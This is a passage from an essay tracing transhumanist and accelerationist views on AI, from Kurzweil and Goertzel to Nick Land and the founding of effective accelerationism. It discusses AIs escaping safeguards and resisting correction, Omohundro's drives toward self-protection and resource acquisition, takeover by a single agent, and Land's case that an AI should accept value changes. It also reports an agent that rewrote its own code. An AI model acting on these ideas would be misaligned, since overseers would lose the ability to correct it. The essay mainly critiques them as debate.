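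Kurzweil relied instead on markets and on humans merging with AI. He expected AI to come from many separate projects, each of which had to satisfy customers, and to become part of human bodies and brains. He thought it would then reflect human values "because it will be us". He admitted that his advice to promote good values in society was vague.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" In Hibbard (2005), *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he predicted that the rich and powerful would enhance themselves first and might not let others follow. He pointed out that nuclear weapons also belong to "us", and nobody leaves them to the free market. In October 2005, Kurzweil himself had joined Joy in opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard also answered the argument that clever machines will escape any safeguard. He said it applies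 only to machines that want to escape, so designers could try to build machines that do not. Nobody in 2005 knew how to do this reliably, but Kurzweil had not shown that it was impossible.

### Kurzweil on a pause and on alignment, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil did not sign it. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), he called the letter's GPT-4 threshold too vague and warned that companies or countries that paused might fall far behind those that refused. He also did not want to delay work on medicine, education and renewable energy. Someone could try to meet these practical objections, for example with a precise limit on computing power and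 a treaty to enforce it. Kurzweil wanted more "tailored" safety measures but did not say what they should be.

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) gave technical safety work more credit than he had in 2005. He wanted researchers to align AI with human wellbeing, and singled out attempts to make an AI output all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear. He also welcomed governments' early steps, including the European Union's AI Act, and expected governments to learn from their mistakes.

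He still put much of his hope in the market, and repeated that AI would reflect human values because it would be "us". But in the same piece he expected military powers to race for superintelligence and perhaps neglect safety. Market acceptance offers little protection against this, because an army may buy a dangerous system just because its rival has one. Merging with AI raises a similar difficulty. Kurzweil expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and himself asked where human decision-making would then be. If most of a merged mind is machine, its safety depends on how well the machine part works.

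Kurzweil is cautiously optimistic at the end of the 2024 piece. He recalls that when he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he takes the fact that it hasn't happened as evidence that people can handle dangerous technology.

In January 2026 Kurzweil opened the online event at which old members of the Extropians list debated AI. Mindplex reports that he predicted people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science can prove it. He had predicted much the same in 2005, arguing that machines would eventually show all the subtle signs of feeling that people do. This is a prediction about human attitudes, and people could regard a machine as conscious even if it were unsafe.

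### The 2029 forecast in 2026

The event's organisers, the Human+ AI Project, credited Kurzweil with 35 years of accurate predictions. His date for human-level AI once seemed outrageously early to many people but now looks moderate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

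The AI Futures Project's second-quarter update moved its dates slightly earlier again. An automated coder is a narrower milestone than Kurzweil's, which was a machine that could convince judges in a demanding Turing test that it was human. Even so, a forecast of 2028 for an automated coder makes 2029 look plausible for Kurzweil's milestone.

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's 1999 prediction will be an impressive success, but it will not confirm his law of accelerating returns. Cheap computing arrived later than he expected, and AI companies made up for the delay by spending heavily on data centres and finding a way to build the software without fully understanding the brain.

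Kurzweil also predicted a 16-year gap between human-level AI and the singularity, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. He told More that human life would not be transformed as soon as a machine passed the Turing test, because nanotechnology, brain science and other fields would still need time to mature. In 2002, Yudkowsky found a similar gap bizarre because he expected superhuman AI to speed up everything that came after it, which would leave people much less time.

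## Transhumanists who build AGI and want it decentralised, 2001 to 2026

Other transhumanists were trying to build the human-level AI that Kurzweil forecast. In 2001 Peter Voss, who had already taken a software company public, was running a2i2, a small firm trying to build general intelligence. According to *The Future Is Extropian*, David McFadzean worked there until 2003 with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. The Human+ AI Project credits Voss with helping to develop the term "AGI". In 2009 he founded SmartAction, which automated call centres. His present company, Aigo, aims to give everyone a personal assistant that learns.

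The project, which includes Voss in its 2026 discussions, argues that the usual thought experiments about runaway machines assume rigid goals and ignore the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. That argument is reasonable for call-centre software, because a company can withdraw a bad version, but it is less reassuring for a machine that could resist correction.

Voss and Legg both worked for companies that own what they build, so transhumanists could want AGI without wanting it decentralised. Ben Goertzel, who wrote *The Extropian Creed*, has wanted decentralised AGI since the 1990s.

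### Goertzel at the Singularity Institute

In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast, Goertzel recalled that the Extropians' politics had annoyed him. Most of them seemed to be right-wing libertarians, and he was "sort of an anarcho-socialist". He still hired one of the libertarians, Alexander Chislenko, for his first AI company, Webmind. His own reason for wanting decentralisation came from the design of the internet, and he thought an AI should likewise run on computers all over the world, with no central owner.

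Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky once visited Webmind and told the staff to stop work, at a time when Yudkowsky believed that he alone knew how to build a safe superintelligence. The Singularity Institute nevertheless made Goertzel its Director of Research. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* dates the appointment to early 2007. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute's support dwindled after it changed leaders, and Goertzel gave up the title. He later wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had directed there.

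### The "Scary Idea"

By October 2010, readers influenced by the institute were telling Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure of its safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

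He could find no clear argument for this claim in the institute's writings, so he assembled one himself. In the full essay, which the transhumanist think tank IEET republished, he attributes four premises to the institute.

| Premise | Goertzel's response |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced |
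| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have kept changing and already take many forms |
| At some level of intelligence an AGI will probably improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people cannot stop | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent person |
| A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly will very probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist | Unknown, because the odds depend on features of the AGI that experiments will have to reveal |

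Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from the premises. The fourth matters most, because it turns the lack of a proof into near-certain disaster.

He also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. It would depend on current physics, which may change, and on a mathematical definition of friendliness, which nobody had. Legg had similarly argued in 2006 that no one can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard agreed with Legg, since a machine's intentions are part of the physical world too.

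These objections weaken the demand for proof, but they do not make AGI safer. Suppose a reader gives each of the last three premises a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all three are true is about 22%. This reader should reject the claim that disaster is "highly likely", but would still face a more than one in five chance of it. Goertzel was right that showing something is possible is different from showing it is likely, but a decision about whether to build AGI can depend on probabilities well below "likely".

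He wanted to go ahead despite the danger, partly because he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He also thought advanced AGI might be humanity's best protection against other technologies. It could cure diseases too, so he joked that people who held it back over speculative fears were "killing my grandma". He proposed to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology.

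### The replies from Hanson and the institute

Robin Hanson's reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), supported Goertzel's policy for a gloomier reason. Hanson doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, or that a small, secretive team could restrain it with a proof. But he thought it inevitable that competition would eventually produce creatures whose values people dislike. He found this acceptable, if not ideal, because people's values already differ from their ancestors'. A world government strong enough to prevent the change seemed worse to him.

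In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one commenter argued, much as Forste had in 1996, that a very intelligent mind would find cooperation worthwhile. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone less able. Other commenters pointed out that this principle compares trading only with leaving the other party alone. Suppose a machine could make 100 units of a product from the land and energy that some people need to make one. The machine would gain at most one unit by trading with them, and up to 100 by taking their resources.

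The institute's fullest response came from its director, Luke Muehlhauser, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, had told his class at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care. When he pressed her, she fell back on the claim that any risk of extinction called for great caution.

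Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write one for whatever he ended up believing. The concession was a victory for Goertzel, but it was about the state of the institute's arguments and didn't settle how dangerous AGI was.

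Later that month Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, tried to fill the gap with a draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). Sotala agreed that random minds were irrelevant, but argued that even the carefully raised AGI in Goertzel's plan would probably turn out unfriendly. It would have to learn concepts such as happiness from human behaviour, and many slightly different concepts would fit that behaviour. Without the biases that people share, it would probably learn the wrong ones, and its teachers could not inspect its mind well enough to notice. Even an AGI that understood what its teachers had meant might not act on it. Sotala pointed out that people still feel hungry after they realise that eating no longer serves its evolutionary purpose.

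Language models have since weakened part of this argument, because they handle human concepts far better than Sotala's premises would suggest. But they have not removed the problem of motivation, which Bostrom pointed out to Yudkowsky in 1998.

In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, "dishonest and misleading". He thinks it is probably true in principle, but that the important question is which combinations people are likely to build. He has a mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence of the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself. He has not managed to show that a nasty machine would become kind, or that his argument holds for machines of roughly human ability, which people would have to raise first.

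### How to raise an open-source AGI

Goertzel did not expect a guarantee that AGI would be friendly, so he looked for ways to improve the odds. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recommended teaching an AGI ethics much as people teach children, through examples, habits, empathy and reasoning. In a game world, for instance, human players would reward or scold an OpenCog character, which would also watch how the players treated each other. The teachers would have to follow their own rules, and the AGI would need stable goals at the top of its motivational system. The characters Goertzel and Pitt were testing had simpler goals, such as keeping up their energy and seeking company.

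Goertzel and Pitt wanted people with opposing views to choose a powerful AGI's goals by working through possible futures together until each side found enough of its own view in the result. Negotiators had used a similar method during the end of apartheid in South Africa. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have had a machine work out humanity's shared wishes, but Goertzel and Pitt thought people should do this themselves.

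They also wanted AGI to arrive soon but to improve itself slowly, with people closely involved. They hoped to develop AGI and its ethics together before computing became so plentiful that careless developers could build AGI by brute force. That reason for haste is now much weaker. Goertzel told Shapira that trillion-dollar companies are now pursuing AGI, so his chance to get ahead of them has largely passed.

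### SingularityNET

Goertzel has developed AGI software since 2017 within SingularityNET, a project to let AI programs run and trade on many people's computers without a central owner. A blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, tracks payments in a digital token. For example, one program could take a user's order for a market report, then pay a second program to collect data and a third to check the figures. Goertzel expects professional users to pay perhaps $500 a month in ordinary money, which the system would convert into tokens for them. The project also pays developers from a reserve of tokens.

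In 2024 SingularityNET and two other projects formed the ASI Alliance and merged their tokens into one, named ASI after artificial superintelligence. The tokens were worth $541 million in total when Goertzel spoke to Shapira. Goertzel admitted that "hype goes faster than technology," and the tokens' market value is weak evidence about the AI itself.

By his account, the programmers spent three years on Hyperon, an open-source framework that combines neural networks with logic and other methods, and it now basically works at scale. They have also released a prototype AI agent, OmegaCLAW, which remembers what it has done and why, and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes disabled itself this way, so they made it test changes on a copy first. The alliance planned to launch its own blockchain around the end of 2026.

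None of this is AGI, and OmegaCLAW gets much of its ability from standard large language models. Decentralised payments do not help much if only a few companies can afford to train the models it relies on. Goertzel hopes to overcome this with volunteer programmers, as Linux did, and by pooling the processors in people's phones and laptops. He is also starting OpenBGI, which combines a company with a nonprofit, because the work needs more computing power and people.

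### Whether many developers are safer than one

The best argument for decentralisation is that it keeps a small group from gaining too much power. Hibbard wrote that the people who build superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, so the public must be able to see what they are doing. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments keep secret. A small group that used such weapons would destroy much of its own wealth, but a group that used AI selfishly would grow richer and could stop anyone else from building a rival. Mark Miller, another Extropian, also fears a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single agent in control of the whole world.

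In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) criticised Bostrom's book of the same name, which he read as suggesting that governments might restrict advanced AI work to a few approved researchers. Goertzel and Pitt had already listed ways such a group could fail: someone might corrupt its leaders, seize the project by force or persuade a member to defect. But publishing a design spreads power only among people who can afford to run it, and few can if the machine costs billions.

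Openness should also help people find mistakes. Goertzel and Pitt cited a maxim of open-source programmers, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hibbard added that even a proof of safety would need many independent checkers. Public review works well for code that people can read, but a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can read like a program. Outsiders can still test a published model and find faults in it.

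Correcting the faults is harder, because the developer cannot recall the weights and anyone may have kept a copy. Linux users install security patches to stay safe, but a person who wants a model for its dangerous abilities has no reason to install a patch that removes them.

Goertzel and Pitt were encouraged that terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public. They thought members of these groups usually lacked the skill to turn it into working technology. A capable AI could supply that skill, so this protection weakens as AI improves.

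Hibbard argued that well-meaning people should counter misuse by building better AIs and using them to stop the bad ones. He expected years or even decades to pass between human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence, which would give democratic governments time to win. Goertzel now expects AGI to become far more capable than people within six to twelve months. He and Pitt conceded that a community of AGIs could not protect itself against a member that suddenly leapt ahead and changed its values.

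Whether many developers are safer than one depends on how often the others can contain a failure. In an invented example, a single developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of 20 independent developers has a 1% chance. Together the 20 have an 18% chance of causing at least one, although each is ten times safer than the single developer. If the others can contain half of all failures, the group's risk falls to about 9.5%, slightly below the single developer's.

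Competition may also make the machines themselves more dangerous. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel accepted that this argument seems to hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources. He doubted the future would look like that, and expected a "mindplex", a network of minds connected closely enough to be something between a society and a single mind. But a market in which programs with different owners earn tokens from one another looks a lot like the competition he described.

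Decentralisation also makes AI harder to stop. Goertzel's plan in 2010 allowed for a pause if early experiments went badly, but nobody can order a network without a controller to pause. The technologist Jaron Lanier raised a related problem in a January 2026 debate with Goertzel, saying that "Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI", according to IT Brief UK's *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026). These objections apply more strongly to releasing the most capable models to everyone than to letting outsiders inspect and test AI.

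### Hugo de Garis and the race to superintelligence

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, a friend of Goertzel's, forecast in his 2005 book *The Artilect War* that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people late in this century. He called those who wanted to build the machines "Cosmists" and their opponents "Terrans". As Goertzel and Pitt summarise his view, a vastly superior mind would almost certainly not care about human welfare, just as people seldom consider the interests of less intelligent creatures. Terrans who believed this would have to strike before the machines existed, because they could not win afterward.

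Under this forecast, the two sides would have decades to organise. If AGI arrives around 2029, as Goertzel expects, it may come before any Terran armies exist. Decentralised development would also leave the Terrans with no central laboratory to attack, which might discourage a war or spread it across many countries.

Goertzel fears a conflict over who controls AGI. He told Shapira that the greatest danger lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin might each use an early AGI for their own ends. He thinks a benevolent world government is unrealistic and would rather have groups in every country working on AGI. He describes himself as "more d/acc than e/acc"; d/acc is Vitalik Buterin's proposal to favour defensive and decentralised technology.

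When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent", because he thinks nobody can calculate it. He added that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could destroy humanity without AGI, and that an estimate would not change what he does. But he also defends AGI as protection against those dangers, which makes sense only if AGI removes more danger than it adds. Even a rough estimate would help show whether it does.

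Shapira then asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would, because he expected to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government, and would still be ahead if everyone moved twice as fast. But if he were four years from AGI and his nearest rival six, doubling their speed would cut those times to two and three years. His lead would shrink from two years to one, while the people who had to raise his AGI and teach it to be kind would work no faster.

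## Nick Land's accelerationism as another line of descent, 1992 to 2022

Goertzel was in a hurry because he hoped to raise a kind AGI before less careful people built one that wasn't. The British philosopher Nick Land also welcomed speed, but did not expect people to benefit from it or necessarily survive it. Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, calls Land's thought an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction" in *The no-human future* (2026).

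Land taught at the University of Warwick, in England, and began as an enemy of capitalism. In *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings from 1987 to 2007, the editors summarise an early essay in which he looked to a militant and even violent feminism to bring down nation-states and patriarchy. By 1993, a year after his first book, he had changed sides. Lê argues that Land's underlying aim was still to attack the belief that the universe revolves around people. Land had decided that capitalism would do this more thoroughly than any revolutionary.

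In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, a feminist philosopher of technology, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick. Its members mixed philosophy with science fiction, the occult and electronic music, and took a good deal of amphetamine. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9 were among its members and associates. Land resigned from the university in 1998. According to Spike Art Magazine, Warwick denies in its official records that the unit ever existed. Land moved to Shanghai, and in the 2010s he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a right-wing movement that rejects democracy.

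### Capital as an intelligence that builds itself

In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". He thought this intelligence had to assemble itself entirely from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In his account, people supply it with labour and inventions, and their desires lead them to buy things, which pays for more production. He expected markets to dissolve the "human security system", his name for all the institutions and habits that keep people as they are, including states, families and the sense of being a single self.

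In Land's account, greed is hardly a human trait. He argued, for example, that an investor trying to double $10 billion has no private need for the money and works as a component in a mechanism for expanding capital.

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) explained that capitalism accelerates through positive feedback. Industry and commerce stimulate each other. For example, cheaper goods enlarge a market, and the larger market pays for more factories. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. Land thought the capitalist process had no purpose except its own growth, and wrote that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

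Land also thought acceleration was leaving people less time to make decisions. Institutions assume they will have as long to deliberate as they had in the past, but the events they deliberate about come faster and faster. A public debate about acceleration would therefore probably begin too late to change anything.

The phrase "invasion from the future" is harder to accept. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona sees in it a "near-mystical" view of time, in which the future acts on the past. Much of the argument does not depend on this view. Investors who expect powerful AI pay engineers to build it now, so a belief about the future can help bring about that future through ordinary causes.

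Land presented his best-known text, "Meltdown", at a Warwick conference in May 1994. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes him twitching under an oversized black jumper and sometimes whispering, and says few people at the time had any idea what he was talking about. His subject was a "technocapital singularity" that had captured the Earth during the Renaissance. He listed ten dates on the way to its climax: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011.

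Each gap between these dates is half as long as the one before, from 256 years down to one. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to one year, and the series ends in 2012. The Yudkowsky calculation that Hanson criticised in 1998 has the same form, but Yudkowsky argued that his intervals would shrink because faster computers would do the research. Land attached no events or measurements to his dates. He declared that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," but 2012 passed without this happening.

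A failed date does not refute Land's wider theory. A more basic problem is that positive feedback alone does not make something intelligent, since a forest fire also feeds itself. His view of markets as a way of processing information is more plausible, because prices do combine the knowledge of many people, but prices also depend on what those people want. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, finds contradictions in his work that give reason to doubt whether capital can break away from human beings as completely as he hoped.

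Land acknowledged part of this problem in "CyberGothic", published in 1998. He wrote that machines could not yet reproduce by themselves, so they remained parasites on human society. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, a police force called Turing keeps AIs from becoming too powerful, and Land remarked that only this force allows human history to last until the time of the novel. Land sided with the AIs, but his reading of the novel implies that people could hold them back as long as they still needed human help.

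### How a critic named accelerationism

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the term "accelerationism" in 2010, in *The Persistence of the Negative*, as a label for something he opposed. Land had not used it for his own philosophy in the 1990s. According to Lê, Noys meant a branch of French theory whose followers wanted to radicalise capitalism on the principle of "the worse the better". Noys did not name Land in that book, but connected him to accelerationism in *Malign Velocities* (2014). In an endorsement printed in the 2014 book, the critic Alexander Galloway says it dismisses accelerationism for its "capitalophilia".

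Land accepted the name and credited Noys with it, but traced the idea back much further. In 1848 Karl Marx said he favoured free trade because it would break up old nations, sharpen the conflict between workers and owners, and so hasten the revolution. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its tendencies further, and suggested that they "accelerate the process". Marx, Deleuze and Guattari hoped this would lead to something beyond capitalism. Land dropped that goal and argued that capitalism destroys and remakes itself more thoroughly than any revolution could, so intensifying it is the same as destroying it.

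In their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" (2013), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to give accelerationism a goal again. They agreed with Land that capitalism presents itself as a force for ever faster innovation, but called his view of it myopic. They wanted the left to give up its attachment to local, small-scale protest and use advanced technology to build a future after capitalism. Their position became known as left-accelerationism, and Land's support for capitalism as right-accelerationism. Monoskop's bibliography lists a response to the manifesto by the Italian Marxist Antonio Negri on 7 February 2014, and the first part of Land's annotations a week later.

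Land's main objection was that Srnicek and Williams had drawn an artificial line between capitalism and technological acceleration. He wrote in 2017 that anything that can keep society accelerating must "by essence" be capital. This makes his claim true by definition, so it doesn't settle whether a socialist government could speed up technology for decades. If one did, Land would have to call its planning ministry a form of capital. By 2017 he had more sympathy for a group of younger writers who called themselves "unconditional" accelerationists and took neither side.

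White supremacists have since used the word "accelerationism" in an unrelated sense, for terrorism intended to bring on a race war. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used it this way.

### The argument against orthogonality

In the 2010s Land attacked the orthogonality thesis on his blog. Goertzel also disputes the thesis. Jessica Taylor, who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Bostrom's version, in which he claims only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore have the final goal of making paperclips.

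Land started from the drives Omohundro had described, which include self-improvement, self-protection and the pursuit of resources. AI safety researchers accept that most advanced AIs would have these drives, but regard them as means to some further end. Land replied that every end in nature began as a means and then grew in importance. Animals value food and sex for their own sake, for example, but both began as means of survival or reproduction. He also argued that an intelligence that uses all its abilities to improve itself will defeat one that uses some of them to make paperclips, so the goal that lasts should be the growth of intelligence itself.

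Pollack points out in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that the argument applies beyond computers. When a company pursues resources as an end in itself, a believer in orthogonality sees people mistaking a means for an end and thinks they should resist. On Land's view, there is no mistake, because no higher end was ever available.

Land also rewrote a thought experiment that AI safety researchers use. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he does not want people to die, and the story is meant to show why an intelligent agent would protect its present goals. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thought Gandhi should take it. He argued that refusing puts a fixed value above thinking, and that anyone who defends that choice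 by reasoning already relies on thought as the higher authority.

AI safety writers usually answer that Land has shown only that agents with different goals will want the same means. A person who wants to cure cancer and a person who wants to rob a bank may both want money, but their purposes still differ. Evolution also counts against him, since natural selection rewarded only reproduction, yet it produced creatures that care about music, justice and their friends, and that use contraception. If means can turn into ends so easily, many different ends are possible.

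Land is right that competition puts an AI at a disadvantage if it spends resources on anything besides growth. Suppose two AIs can each double their resources every year by reinvesting everything, but one of them first spends 1% of its resources on paperclips each year. Its rival will be about 2.7 times as large after a century and about 150 times as large after five centuries. But an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips would see this too. It could reinvest everything until it had no rivals left and make its paperclips afterward. Until then, nobody could tell it apart from an AI that wanted only to grow, and selection could not remove its goal. Land's conclusion requires competition that never ends, whereas Bostrom thought that a single agent might end it by gaining control of the whole world. Intelligence also uses energy, so competition does not always favour more of it,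 and bacteria have done very well without any.

Gandhi can refuse the second pill without rejecting reason. He only has to estimate how likely it is to turn him into someone who would do terrible things and decide that the risk is too high. He can also keep learning by slower methods that let him notice when his values begin to shift. Refusing to think about the pill at all would be a rejection of reason.

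Taylor takes a position between the two sides and credits Land with inspiring much of it. In Taylor's view, an agent's goals can't be neatly separated from the beliefs it changes as it learns, because some of its values depend on how it understands the world. This is a reasonable criticism of the strictest form of orthogonality, but it gives little support to Land's stronger claim, since goals may shift with intelligence without all shifting in the same direction.

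A machine whose goal was to increase its own intelligence would have as much use for the atoms in human bodies as one whose goal was to make paperclips. Land accepted this and said the complaint that humanity would be doomed was only an expression of fear. He had a point, because a frightening conclusion can still be true. But the people who decide whether to build such a machine are making a choice as well as a prediction, and the prospect of their own deaths is an excellent reason not to build it.

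### Land and the Extropians compared

Both philosophies celebrate markets, machines and the end of human limits, so they can sound alike in a short quotation, but they differ on four basic questions.

| Question | Land | Extropians |
|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Capital, which uses people as its material | People who invent, trade and improve themselves |
| Who benefits? | The process itself, which has no aim beyond growth | Individuals, through longer lives and greater abilities |
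| Can people steer? | Hardly, and they have less and less time to try | More thought so; Kurzweil thought they could influence the direction more than the pace |
| Is humanity's replacement a loss? | No | Usually yes, unless people themselves become the successors |

Extropianism and Land's accelerationism are most alike in their views of markets. More's early principle of Spontaneous Order and Land's theory of capital both describe an order that nobody plans. Extropians valued this order because it lets people pursue their own aims without a ruler, while Land was interested in the order itself rather than the people in it.

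Land and the Extropians differed most over death. Many Extropians hoped that doctors would freeze their bodies and one day revive them. Land opened "CyberGothic" with a passage about such a revival from Ed Regis's 1995 book on nanotechnology, then mocked the wish for immortality as a decadent Western dream. He would have seen someone who hoped to live for a thousand years as part of the human security system.

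The table describes Extropians in general, but Moravec and the young Yudkowsky fit it badly. Moravec was content for machines to replace biological people, but he thought of the machines as humanity's children, while Land thought of them as invaders. Yudkowsky put the singularity ahead of humanity because he thought a superintelligence might discover what was truly right, an idea Land did not share.

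Land read some of the same authors as the Extropians. In "Machinic Desire" he quoted Moravec's *Mind Children* on a theory that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves and that carbon-based life later displaced them. Moravec thought another such change was under way, and Land took the displacement of the crystals as a precedent for machines displacing life. In "Meltdown" he quoted Eric Drexler's claim that molecular machinery would be the greatest technological breakthrough in history. Land called the claim misleading because he did not think history would survive the breakthrough.

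This shared reading is the only well-supported connection between Land and the Extropians in the 1990s. The index to *Fanged Noumena* has entries for Moravec, Drexler and Marvin Minsky, but none for Max More, Tom Bell, Vernor Vinge, extropy or transhumanism. An index can miss passing references, and it cannot rule out a conversation at a conference. Land later wrote about "extropy" as well as entropy, and may have borrowed the word from the movement. The word alone is weak evidence, since other writers had coined it or a very similar one before Bell did.

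### What would make a later movement Land's heir

Citing Land's texts and building on them would link a movement to him, and e/acc's founding text does cite him in a footnote. How much e/acc inherited from him would still depend on which ideas it took. A belief that free markets speed up technology, or that regulators should leave AI companies alone, would not be enough to show his influence, because e/acc's members could have found both ideas in Hayek, Ayn Rand or the Extropian Principles.

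Land's distinctive claim is that capital and technology form a single process with its own direction, which people serve only as long as it requires them. If a movement adopted his word "technocapital" but promised that the process would make everyone richer and healthier, it would be using his description to reach the opposite conclusion. To be fully his heirs, its members would also have to value the growth of intelligence for its own sake and still want acceleration even if they were convinced that no human would survive it.

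## The founding of effective accelerationism and its argument from thermodynamics

On 31 May 2022 a Twitter user called jayden wrote, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys," and tagged three other pseudonymous accounts: swarthy, bayeslord and Beff Jezos. Swarthy supplied the name, "effective accelerationism", or e/acc for short. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces these first messages. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and many of whose members fear advanced AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Beff Jezos later admitted his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

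He still had a serious complaint, writing on 1 June that e/acc was what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI.

Swarthy had already published a longer statement as a numbered list. Its overarching goal was to "preserve the light of consciousness", a phrase Elon Musk had used on Twitter in 2018. Swarthy argued that technology and markets were accelerating together and that nobody could stop them. Better technology would make it easier to wipe out all conscious life nearby, but trying to stall progress had risks too. People could still influence how the "technocapital singularity" arrived, and e/acc would try to make the singularity as likely as possible so that new forms of consciousness could flourish.

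The post quotes Nick Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism, including his remark that accelerationism is "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". This is a more direct link to Land than the footnote in the founders' later, better-known text. But swarthy gave the process a purpose beyond its own growth, which Land thought was its only one.

At the start of December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing and helped develop Google's software for quantum machine learning. Verdon had also founded the chip company Extropic. He gave his account on 8 December in Upstream's podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), alongside bayeslord. By then e/acc had attracted Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

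### From physics to the "will of the universe"

Verdon and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They described it as quickly assembled notes, so it leaves gaps. Their argument has six main steps.

1. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, which is energy available to do work, and turns it into entropy. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.
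2. Many copies of a living thing use up free energy faster than one does. This is why life replicates, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, because it lets a creature find useful patterns in its surroundings. Consciousness appears when intelligence becomes great enough.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
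5. The whole system adapts faster when its parts vary. Central control reduces variety, and the people at the centre know too little to steer anyway.
6. People should therefore help the process accelerate, follow the "will of the universe", and let intelligence spread beyond biological bodies and beyond the Earth.

The first four steps describe how the world works. The fifth adds a judgement about policy, and the sixth tells people what to do.

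### England's bound on self-replication

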